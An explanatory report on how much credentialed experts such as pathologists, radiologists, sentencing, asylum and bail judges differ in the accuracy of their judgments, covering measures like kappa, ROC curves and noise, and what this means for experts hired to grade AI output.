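# How much credentialed experts vary in the quality of their judgment, and what that means for overseeing AI

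## What makes an expert's judgment reliable, and how is that measured?

A credentialed expert, such as a licensed radiologist or a sitting judge, holds the degree, licence, certification or appointment that a field requires for practice. Most people who depend on such experts never check their judgments, because checking would take a second expert. Researchers in medicine, law, science, software and forecasting have checked them, either by giving many experts the same case or by comparing an expert's judgments with what later happened. They found that people with the same credential often disagree, and that some are right more often than others.

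This matters more now that AI developers buy expert judgment in bulk. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe start-ups that contract with lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors to grade AI models' answers. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, contractors also write questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what makes the answer ideal. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training AI models, points out that developers still depend on people when they use automated graders, because they validate those graders against expert labels.

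The companies that sell this work advertise their experts' résumés, and much of the selection also depends on résumés. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, required experts to have at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition and promotion, followed by a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that expert networks, which connect clients with specialists, have added identity checks and questions meant to detect AI avatars. Those checks can show that a specialist is real, but they don't measure how often the specialist is right.

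In this report, a rater is an expert who judges a case, paper, program or answer, and an overseer is an expert who grades, checks or corrects an AI system's output. The effective pool is the group of credential holders whose judgment meets a stated standard on a stated task, and it is presumably smaller than the group who hold the credential. Estimating its size requires a way to measure judgment, and the common measures do not all capture the same thing.

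### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is how often judgments match the truth, or the reference answer that researchers treat as correct because it is the best available. Agreement is how often two raters give the same judgment, right or wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 scans show cancer, and two doctors flag the same 10 scans, of which only 5 show cancer. The doctors agree perfectly, but both have missed half the cancers. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, compares this kind of shared error to five shooters whose shots cluster tightly below and to the left of the bullseye. Experts who learned from the same textbooks can easily make the same errors.

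If a question has one right answer and two raters answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. The expert graders in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time. If one piece of work in each comparison was truly better, or the two truly tied, the graders were wrong at least 14.5% of the time on average. The real figure could be much higher, because two graders who agree can both be wrong. However, the graders weighed style and appearance as well as correctness, so some of their disagreement may reflect taste rather than error.

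A single accuracy figure can mislead too. A doctor who calls all 100 scans clear is right 90% of the time. Medical researchers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of positive cases the rater calls positive, and specificity, the share of negative cases the rater calls negative. The doctor who never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. The two doctors who flagged the same 10 scans each have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 94%. When raters also state how sure they are, researchers can measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgment proves right. A well-calibrated rater is right in about 70% of the cases they call 70% likely.

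### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time, and when positives are rare they will agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Take two doctors who each call 10 of 100 scans positive and who coincide on 5 of them. Each doctor then has 5 positives that the other called negative, which leaves 85 scans that both called negative. Raw agreement is 5 + 85 out of 100, or 90%. Had each doctor picked 10 scans at random, both would have said "positive" on 1% of scans (0.1 × 0.1) and "negative" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the doctors could have achieved beyond chance:

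kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A widely used scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses the scale but says its categories are arbitrary. The two doctors' kappa of 0.44 is easier to understand from the scans they flag. When one flags a scan, the other also flags it half the time.

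Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the mix of cases. If the same two doctors had each called 50 scans positive and still agreed on 90 of the 100, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) warn in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that when nearly all the cases are alike, kappa can fall close to 0 even though raters agree on 85% of them. A difference in kappa between two fields may therefore reflect the cases as much as the experts.

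For scores on a scale, such as a reviewer's mark for a paper, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things judged. If it is 0.3, then 30% of the variation comes from the papers and the rest comes from the reviewers and random error. This measure also depends on the material, so the same reviewers, making errors of the same size, will produce a lower intraclass correlation on papers of similar quality than on papers that vary widely.

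### Skill and threshold

Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five experienced obstetricians classify the same 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 6 and 9 traces abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Across all five, the average pair agrees on 73% of traces and kappa is 0.45. Without the fifth, agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. We can't conclude from these figures that the fifth obstetrician is a weaker judge, because he or she may see exactly what the others see and want less evidence before calling a trace abnormal.

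A rater's skill is how well they tell cases apart, and their threshold is how much evidence they want before saying yes. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates the two. Each scan can be thought of as raising some degree of suspicion in the rater, with scans of sick patients tending to raise more, though the two groups overlap. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy patients the rater would flag, at every threshold the rater could adopt. Changing the threshold moves the rater along the curve, while greater skill raises the whole curve. The table gives three points from each of two curves, one for a stronger rater and one for a weaker rater. Suspicion is assumed to follow a bell curve in both groups of patients, with the group averages two standard deviations apart for the stronger rater and one for the weaker.

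| Healthy patients flagged | Sick patients flagged, stronger rater | Sick patients flagged, weaker rater |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 69% | 31% |
| 16% | 84% | 50% |
| 31% | 93% | 69% |

The area under the curve summarizes a rater's skill as the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient looks more suspicious to the rater than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.92 for the stronger rater here and 0.76 for the weaker, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

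Suppose two raters both have the stronger curve, but one is strict and works at the top row while the other is cautious and works at the bottom row. Even if they always have the same degree of suspicion about a scan, they will disagree on 24% of scans. If half the patients are sick, each rater is right 81% of the time. They are equally skilled and disagree only because they weigh a missed illness against a false alarm differently, so the remedy is to agree on a threshold.

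Averages across raters can mislead for the same reason. The strict and cautious raters average 81% sensitivity and a 19% false positive rate, but the curve they share reaches 87% sensitivity at that rate. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this error has made doctors look worse than they are in comparisons with AI. They reanalysed a well-known skin cancer study that compared a model with the "average dermatologist", and found that only 4 of the study's 22 dermatologists did worse than that average.

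In practice, skill and threshold can be linked. *The role of diagnostic skill*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of work by the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If they were all equally skilled, those who flagged more patients should have missed fewer cases. The economists' explanation is that less skilled radiologists sensibly flag more patients, because a missed pneumonia does more harm than a needless treatment, but still miss more cases. If so, making every radiologist use the same threshold could make outcomes worse.

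### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the scatter in judgments that should be identical "noise" and the error that raters share "bias". Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. They divide noise into three kinds, which two hypothetical judges can illustrate. Judge A gives 8 years for a robbery, 3 for a fraud and 7 for an assault. Judge B gives 5, 4 and 3 years for the same three cases.

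Judge A averages 6 years and Judge B averages 4. That gap in overall severity is level noise. But Judge A is a year more lenient than Judge B on the fraud. Differences in how raters respond to particular kinds of case are pattern noise, which the book considers the largest of the three in many settings. If Judge A would have given the robber 6 years on another day, that difference is occasion noise, the variation in one rater's judgments of the same case at different times. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

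A single round of judgments isn't enough to distinguish pattern noise from occasion noise. Judge A's leniency towards the fraudster might reflect a settled view or a passing mood, and the judge would have to assess the same file again to show which. An employer can correct for level noise by subtracting each rater's usual severity, and can reduce occasion noise by asking the same rater twice, but neither step reduces pattern noise.

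### How much of a measured spread is luck

Any test of raters uses a limited number of cases, so a rater's score is partly luck. For a rater whose true accuracy is *p*, tested on *n* cases, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true accuracy of 75% and 60 cases, the standard error is about 5.6 percentage points, and roughly 95% of scores will fall between 64% and 86%. If 100 raters who are all exactly this good take the test, the best will probably score in the high 80s and the worst around 60%. An employer who kept only the top ten would not get better raters than the ones let go.

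The usual correction is to subtract the variance that chance would produce from the variance in the scores. Chance alone would give the scores of many such raters a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If the actual standard deviation is 8, the standard deviation of their true accuracy is about 5.7 (the square root of 8² − 5.6²). Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate precisely, because only the positive cases count towards it. In a test of 100 scans, 10 of them with cancer, the standard error on a true sensitivity of 75% is nearly 14 percentage points. The number of raters also matters when the aim is to describe a profession. In the obstetricians' example, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer found a similar problem in a prominent comparison of an AI model with four radiologists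 on about 60 cases of pneumonia. The radiologists' area under the curve was 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83, and the model's 0.77 is well within that interval. Better methods can extract more from the same data, but they can't fully make up for a small test.

### What serves as the truth

Every accuracy figure also depends on its reference answer, and some reference answers are weak.

| Field | Usual reference answer | Main weakness |
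|---|---|---|
| Radiology and pathology | A later diagnosis, a biopsy or a panel's consensus | Some missed illness never comes to light, and a biopsy result is itself an expert's reading |
| Sentencing and bail | None for sentences; for bail, a later arrest or missed hearing | Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done |
| Forensic comparison | Samples that researchers took from known sources | Test samples may be easier than real casework |
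| Peer review | Later citations, or errors that researchers planted | Citations also follow fame and fashion |
| Code review | Planted bugs, or bugs that surfaced later | An undiscovered bug counts as correct code |
| Forecasting | Whether the event happened | One outcome cannot show whether "70% likely" was right |
| Grading AI output | An expert's ideal answer, checklist or ranking | The reference comes from the kind of person under test |

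In radiology, a seemingly solid reference standard can miss diagnostic errors. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu counted a pneumonia as missed if the patient returned and was diagnosed with it within days. If a patient with a missed pneumonia recovered at home or went to a hospital outside the data, the error would be counted as a correct negative.

The last row of the table matters most for oversight. A computer can check whether a program runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, and 凤凰网's article describes AI companies spending billions of dollars on professionals' written criteria to fill that gap. In such work, the expert's opinion serves as the reference answer. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 ratings of conversations. They mostly agreed but sometimes differed for good reasons.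 The paper concludes that expert labels of empathic communication are not ground truth, and it evaluates AI models by whether they agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

Many labelling projects instead try to raise agreement. *Thomson* recommends that annotators practise on a batch of difficult cases, reconcile their differences and send any deadlock to a neutral expert. This should remove careless mistakes and clear up vague instructions, but it will also raise agreement even when the annotators settle on the wrong answer. If the agreed labels are wrong in 10% of cases, a rater who makes no mistakes will score 90% against them, while one who shares all the annotators' errors will score 100%. Gold items, the test cases with known answers that employers use to score raters, have the same flaw whenever the "known" answer is a consensus.

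## How much do radiologists and pathologists differ on the same cases?

Radiologists interpret medical images, and pathologists examine tissue under a microscope. Both are easier to test than most experts, because researchers can show the same image or slide to dozens of them. Their errors also matter a great deal, because a pathologist's reading of a biopsy, a small tissue sample, usually decides whether a patient is treated for cancer.

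### Breast biopsies

Between November 2011 and May 2014, a team of US researchers tested 115 pathologists from eight states, all of whom read breast biopsies in their normal work. The team took 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, deliberately including many of the harder diagnoses, and divided them into four sets of 60. Each pathologist read one set, with one slide per biopsy and no time limit, for a total of 6,900 readings.

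Three internationally recognised breast pathologists supplied the reference answers. They read all 240 cases separately, then met to settle their differences. Their initial readings were unanimous on 75% of the cases and matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time. The 115 pathologists matched it 75.3% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the panel, since its members wrote the answers.

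The gap depended heavily on the diagnosis. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts.

| Consensus diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Gave a milder diagnosis | Gave a more severe diagnosis | Panel members who agreed before meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
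| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Pathologists rarely missed invasive cancer, but they agreed with the panel on fewer than half of the atypia readings. A woman whose atypia goes unrecognised may miss extra monitoring, and one whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may have needless surgery or radiation. The disagreements were spread widely across pathologists and cases, so removing a few poor readers or confusing slides would not have solved the problem.

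In practice, pathologists can look at more slides, order special stains or ask a colleague, so they might disagree less than they did when given a single slide. The pathologists in the study said they would have wanted a second opinion on just over a third of their readings, and they matched the panel on 63% of those, compared with 82% of the rest. But there were so many more of the rest that they still included nearly half of all the disagreements. Getting second opinions only when the pathologists wanted them would therefore have left many disagreements in place, although extra slides and stains might have resolved some of them.

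### The spread between individual pathologists

How much the 115 pathologists differed can be estimated from the 95% confidence interval for their average score of 75.3%. The interval runs from 73.4% to 77.0%, and the researchers' formula for it includes the variance of the individual scores, which implies a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With 60 cases each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of about 6 points from real differences between the pathologists.

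If true accuracy follows a bell curve, the middle 80% of these pathologists would match the panel on 68% to 83% of cases in a set like this. Only about one in five would match it on 80% or more. These rough estimates suggest that the pathologists differed substantially in skill, threshold or both, and that few came close to the panel's own 90%.

Pathologists who read 20 or more breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Agreement was 81% among pathologists with a primary academic post and 74% among those with no academic affiliation. It was 78% in practices with at least ten pathologists and 74% in smaller ones. Each difference remained statistically significant when the researchers accounted for the other two.

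Even so, these characteristics are a weak basis for choosing pathologists. An employer who hired only from the busiest group would raise average agreement by about 5 points but exclude 106 of the 115 pathologists. Because that group has only nine pathologists, its true average agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 87%.

### Skin lesions

Several of the same researchers then ran a similar test on moles and melanomas. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had 187 pathologists from ten states each diagnose 48 skin biopsies from a pool of 240. Each slide received an average of ten different diagnostic terms, and one received 18 from 36 pathologists.

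Many of those terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers grouped them into five classes according to what a doctor would do next. Class I needs no further treatment, and classes II and III call for progressively wider removal of skin. Class IV is early invasive melanoma, and class V is thicker melanoma. The participants matched the consensus of three experienced skin pathologists on 52% of all readings: 92% for class I, 25% for class II, 40% for class III, 43% for class IV and 72% for class V.

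This figure is so low partly because of the choice of cases. Only 10% of the test biopsies were class I, compared with 83% in the records of a large health plan. When Elmore and colleagues reweighted the results to match the health plan's mix, they estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. But a pathologist who put every biopsy in class I would also be right about 83% of the time while missing every melanoma, so the higher figure isn't very reassuring.

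A more informative measure is how often the panel would confirm a particular diagnosis. In ordinary practice, it would confirm an estimated 92% of class I diagnoses but only 35% of class III diagnoses. It would downgrade 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses to class I or II. An expert who is reliable on most of a day's work can therefore still be unreliable on the cases where a patient most needs an expert.

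### When the panel may be wrong

All these figures depend on the assumption that the panel is correct, which it may not be. When pathologists disagreed with the skin panel, they gave the milder diagnosis 87% of the time. The pathologists may have missed signs of danger, or the panel may have been too quick to see them.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, a review of how the diagnosis has changed, reports that specialists in skin pathology are more likely than general surgical pathologists to call a borderline lesion a thin melanoma. It also describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined old lesions without knowing the original diagnosis. They classified about a third of the lesions once diagnosed as moles, including atypical moles, as melanomas. The breast researchers acknowledged having no evidence that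 their panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' diagnoses did.

The problem remains when the panel is replaced, though. Elmore and colleagues also tried using the participants' most common diagnosis as the reference answer, either among the 74 with specialist training or certification in skin pathology or among all 187. In classes II, III and IV, more than 40% of readings were still wrong by either standard. In the breast study, using the participants' most common diagnosis for 17 disputed cases barely changed the results.

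The disagreements between participants also set a minimum error rate that doesn't depend on a panel's judgment of the correct answer. Two pathologists who read the same skin biopsy put it in the same class only 55% of the time (kappa 0.42). If each biopsy has one correct class, at least one of two pathologists who disagree must be wrong, so the average error rate on these difficult sets was at least half the 45% disagreement rate, or about 22%.

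### Mammograms in ordinary practice

Screening mammograms, X-rays that check women without symptoms for breast cancer, have a better reference answer. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a US research network, links radiologists' readings to cancer registries. If a radiologist clears a woman and she is diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, the consortium counts the reading as a miss.

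*National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman, Arao and colleagues, 2017) used these records to assess 359 radiologists who had read nearly 1.7 million mammograms. Overall sensitivity was 86.9% and specificity was 88.9%. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did the same for a newer technique that builds a layered image of the breast. Both studies compared individual radiologists' results with ranges that experts had recommended.

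| Measure | Radiologists within the range, digital mammography, 2007–2013 | Radiologists within the range, tomosynthesis, 2011–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Sensitivity | 97.1% | 91.8% |
| Specificity | 63.0% | 74.0% |
| Share of women recalled for more tests | 59.0% | 75.0% |

In the earlier period, 97% of radiologists therefore count as reliable by the standard for missed cancers, but only 63% by the standard for false alarms. The standard for missed cancers also seems lenient. According to BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*, a tenth of the radiologists with enough cases had a sensitivity below 80.7%, yet only about 3% fell outside the recommended range.

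Luck probably explains much of this spread. The middle 80% of those 104 radiologists had sensitivities between 80.7% and 93.8%, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. But each had an average of only 70 cancers to find, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points. The true standard deviation is probably 3 points or less. Luck matters even more in the tomosynthesis study because it included radiologists who had detected as few as ten cancers. Some of the six radiologists out of 73 who fell outside the sensitivity range may have been unlucky.

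Specificity is much easier to measure, because nearly all screened women are free of cancer. The earlier data averaged more than 6,500 cancer-free mammograms per radiologist, so chance would move a typical score by less than half a percentage point. The differences in false-alarm rates are therefore almost entirely real, although they could reflect differences in thresholds or patients as well as skill.

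These records also help answer another objection, that experts behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of which showed cancer. Their average sensitivity was 84%, close to the figure in US practice. Their average specificity was only 64%, and individual scores ranged from 34% to 85%, far too wide a range for luck to explain.

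Specificity was probably low because the radiologists lowered their thresholds. About 15% of the test mammograms showed cancer, compared with roughly 0.6% in US screening, and a false alarm in a test doesn't send a healthy woman for more scans. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of radiologists were different. But if this explanation is right, a test with a high proportion of cancers will exaggerate how often radiologists raise false alarms at work. It could still show which radiologists are better at telling cases apart, if it measures that skill separately from their thresholds.

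### Chest X-rays and the difference between skill and caution

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, made that separation using data from ordinary work. They studied chest X-rays from the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals between 1999 and 2015. Their main sample has 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists.

Only one radiologist read each X-ray in these data, so a fair comparison requires similar groups of patients. The hospitals usually gave each X-ray to whichever radiologist was on call, so among patients who came to the same place at a similar time, the choice of radiologist was close to random. The economists checked this with 77 patient and order characteristics, such as age, vital signs and earlier illnesses. These strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia but barely predicted which radiologist the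 patient would get.

For each radiologist, the economists then calculated two rates. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share of patients who were not diagnosed with pneumonia at first but were at a later visit within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. A similar move in the ranking of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

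Radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also had higher miss rates, which points to a difference in skill. To see why, suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 90 | 120 |
| Pneumonias missed | 5 | 15 |
| Pneumonias caught | 45 | 35 |
| Healthy patients diagnosed | 45 | 85 |

Radiologist B misses more pneumonias and also diagnoses pneumonia in more healthy patients. Greater caution would explain the extra false alarms but not the extra misses, so B must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

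The economists built a statistical model to estimate how much skill varies. In the model, each patient has an underlying degree of illness, and those above a cutoff have pneumonia. The radiologist sees only an imperfect signal of that illness and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal passes a personal threshold. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the illness, where 0 means the radiologist learned nothing from the X-ray and 1 means a perfect reading. The average was 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 0.93 at the 90th.

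The seemingly small gap between those correlations implies very different results for patients. The economists estimated that about 5% of patients had pneumonia. Their model implies that if two radiologists each diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of patients, the one with a skill of 0.93 would catch roughly 90% of the true cases and the one with a skill of 0.76 would catch roughly 65%.

The model also estimates how radiologists weigh the two kinds of error, and this weighting leads the weaker ones to diagnose more. The average radiologist acted as if a missed pneumonia was 6.7 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, and the figure ranged only from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th.

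The economists also simulated what would happen if every radiologist had average skill but kept their own view of how bad a missed pneumonia is compared with a false alarm. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39%, and variation in miss rates fell by 78%. When they instead gave everyone the same view and left skill unchanged, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29% and variation in miss rates did not change significantly. Microeconomic Insights gives the same figures for the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022. A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to be equally cautious would therefore make their diagnosis rates more similar, but they would still differ about as much in how many pneumonias they miss.

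The weak point is the later diagnosis used as the reference answer. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* reports that among veterans hospitalized and treated for pneumonia, the diagnosis changed between the emergency department and discharge in more than half of cases. Some of the "missed" pneumonias were probably something else, and others may have developed after the X-ray.

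However, such errors should affect all radiologists about equally because their patients were similar. The errors would make differences between radiologists harder to detect, but they wouldn't easily make those who diagnose more cases appear to miss more. Chan and colleagues also allowed for pneumonia that developed later, and their main findings held when they counted only missed cases serious enough for a hospital admission. But the emergency physician makes the final diagnosis together with the radiologist, so the measure of skill includes how clearly the radiologist reports what the X-ray shows.

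The model also places every radiologist on a single scale of skill, but experts have individual habits. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists agreed more with their own earlier judgments than with those of other radiologists. The skin pathologists did too, matching their own earlier reading 67% of the time and a colleague's 55%. Two experts with the same overall accuracy may therefore make their mistakes on different patients.

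## How much do judges and forensic examiners differ?

Researchers can give judges the same case file, much as they give pathologists the same slide. But most legal decisions have nothing like a later diagnosis to show which judge was right, so much of the evidence on judges measures agreement. Researchers can measure accuracy in two narrower jobs: deciding who stays in jail before trial and comparing fingerprints.

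### Sentences for the same defendants

In 1974, about 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested how much their own sentences differed. They received the same files on convicted defendants, similar to those courts prepare before sentencing (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). Twenty of the files came from real cases representative of the courts' ordinary work, with identifying details changed. The table shows the sentences in four of these cases, excluding fines and any probation after prison.

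| Case | Most severe | Sixth most severe | Median | Sixth least severe | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 7.5 years | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | Probation |
| 7 | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months | Probation |
| 17 | 3 years | 6 months | Probation | Probation | Probation |

These gaps were not caused by a few eccentric judges. In Case 1, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not all agree on whether to send the defendant to prison. Parole would have narrowed the differences, since the earliest parole dates in Case 1 ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

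Almost all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, so level noise contributed little. Most of the disagreement was pattern noise or occasion noise, which can't be separated when each judge sentences each case only once. Judges with more experience on the federal bench also disagreed widely.

Judges might agree more if they knew more about the defendant. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, raise this objection to their own survey, which gave 264 federal judges seven facts about each of 16 invented cases. The objection is weaker against the 1974 experiment, whose judges had full files and could say that they needed more information. But that experiment predates the federal sentencing guidelines, so it can't show how much federal judges' sentences differ today.

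### Asylum decisions in the same court

Asylum decisions offer more recent evidence from real cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Half of the Miami judges granted asylum to Colombians at less than half or more than one and a half times the court's average rate.

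The judges decided different claims, but their grant rates can be compared fairly if courts assign cases at random, much as hospitals did with the chest X-rays. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, the strength of the claims then can't explain differences in grant rates, provided each judge hears enough cases.

The gaps between judges have remained very large. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York City. These ranges are less informative than the Miami comparison because they combine applicants of all nationalities, and some judges may have heard weaker claims than others.

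### When disagreement is not error

Two judges who give different sentences in the same case may both be right. A judge may want to deter others, reform the offender, keep a dangerous person in prison or give the punishment the crime deserves, and those aims can call for different sentences. No later event can show that 10 years was correct and 5 years was wrong. The disagreement may still be unfair to the defendant who gets the harsher judge, but we can't tell from it which judge has better judgment.

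Asylum is different, at least in principle, because the law defines who qualifies. If the two Miami judges saw equivalent applicants, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. If each claim also had one correct answer, their error rates averaged at least 41%. But we can't tell from the grant rates whether the strict judge, the lenient judge or both made the errors.

Grant rates also change too quickly to be a good measure of skill. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026. The government had replaced many judges, but three-quarters of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with a median increase of 28 percentage points. Changes in policy, caseload or the judges' thresholds seem much more likely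 to explain this than a change in how well the judges could tell strong claims from weak ones.

### How to score a bail judge

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Researchers can therefore evaluate these decisions against whether defendants commit misconduct.

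The judges also oversaw a simple algorithm that scored each defendant on factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, then recommended release or detention. They could override it for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

The economists first had to separate judges' skill from their leniency. A lenient judge releases riskier people, so more of them will miss court or be arrested even if the judge assesses risk perfectly. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 commit misconduct. If only 11 would have done so had the city released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, the judge's overrides led to more misconduct.

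Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The economists estimated this from the records of other judges. Each defendant went to whichever judge was working that shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The economists plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants they released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

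This gave an estimate of how often the whole group would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone in it. The estimate was 13.8% for defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating the estimate at many risk scores showed how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate.

Finally, the economists estimated what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, correcting for luck because some judges had at most a few hundred cases.

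### What the bail judges' overrides achieved

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which suggests that a skilled overseer can improve on it. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version, where they say that "most" judges' overrides were no better than random.

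A rough calculation shows where the claim about random release comes from. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct had everyone been released, then only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have done so. That would mean the judges, on the whole, jailed people who were less risky than the ones they released. The 9% is very uncertain, though, because the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, which grows to about 6 points for the jailed defendants because they are only 17% of the total.

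Luck alone does not explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the earlier half was predicted to be about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group of judges. No other background trait distinguished strong judges from weak ones, including years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree or past work as a prosecutor. Strong and weak judges also overrode the algorithm equally often and treated the facts in its score similarly.

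Weak and strong judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weak judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, which did predict it. In a survey, weak judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while strong judges put more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail.

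Weak judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while strong judges' rates barely changed.

### Does the bail result hold up?

The economists repeated the analysis under different assumptions.

| Version of the analysis | Judges who did worse than the algorithm |
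|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% |
| Weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society | 91% |
| Extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge | At least 87% |
| A different correction for luck | 92% |
| A more sophisticated algorithm | 95% |
| Separate groups by race, age, education or charge | At least 74% in every group |
| Assuming nothing about jailed defendants | Anywhere from 0% to 98% |

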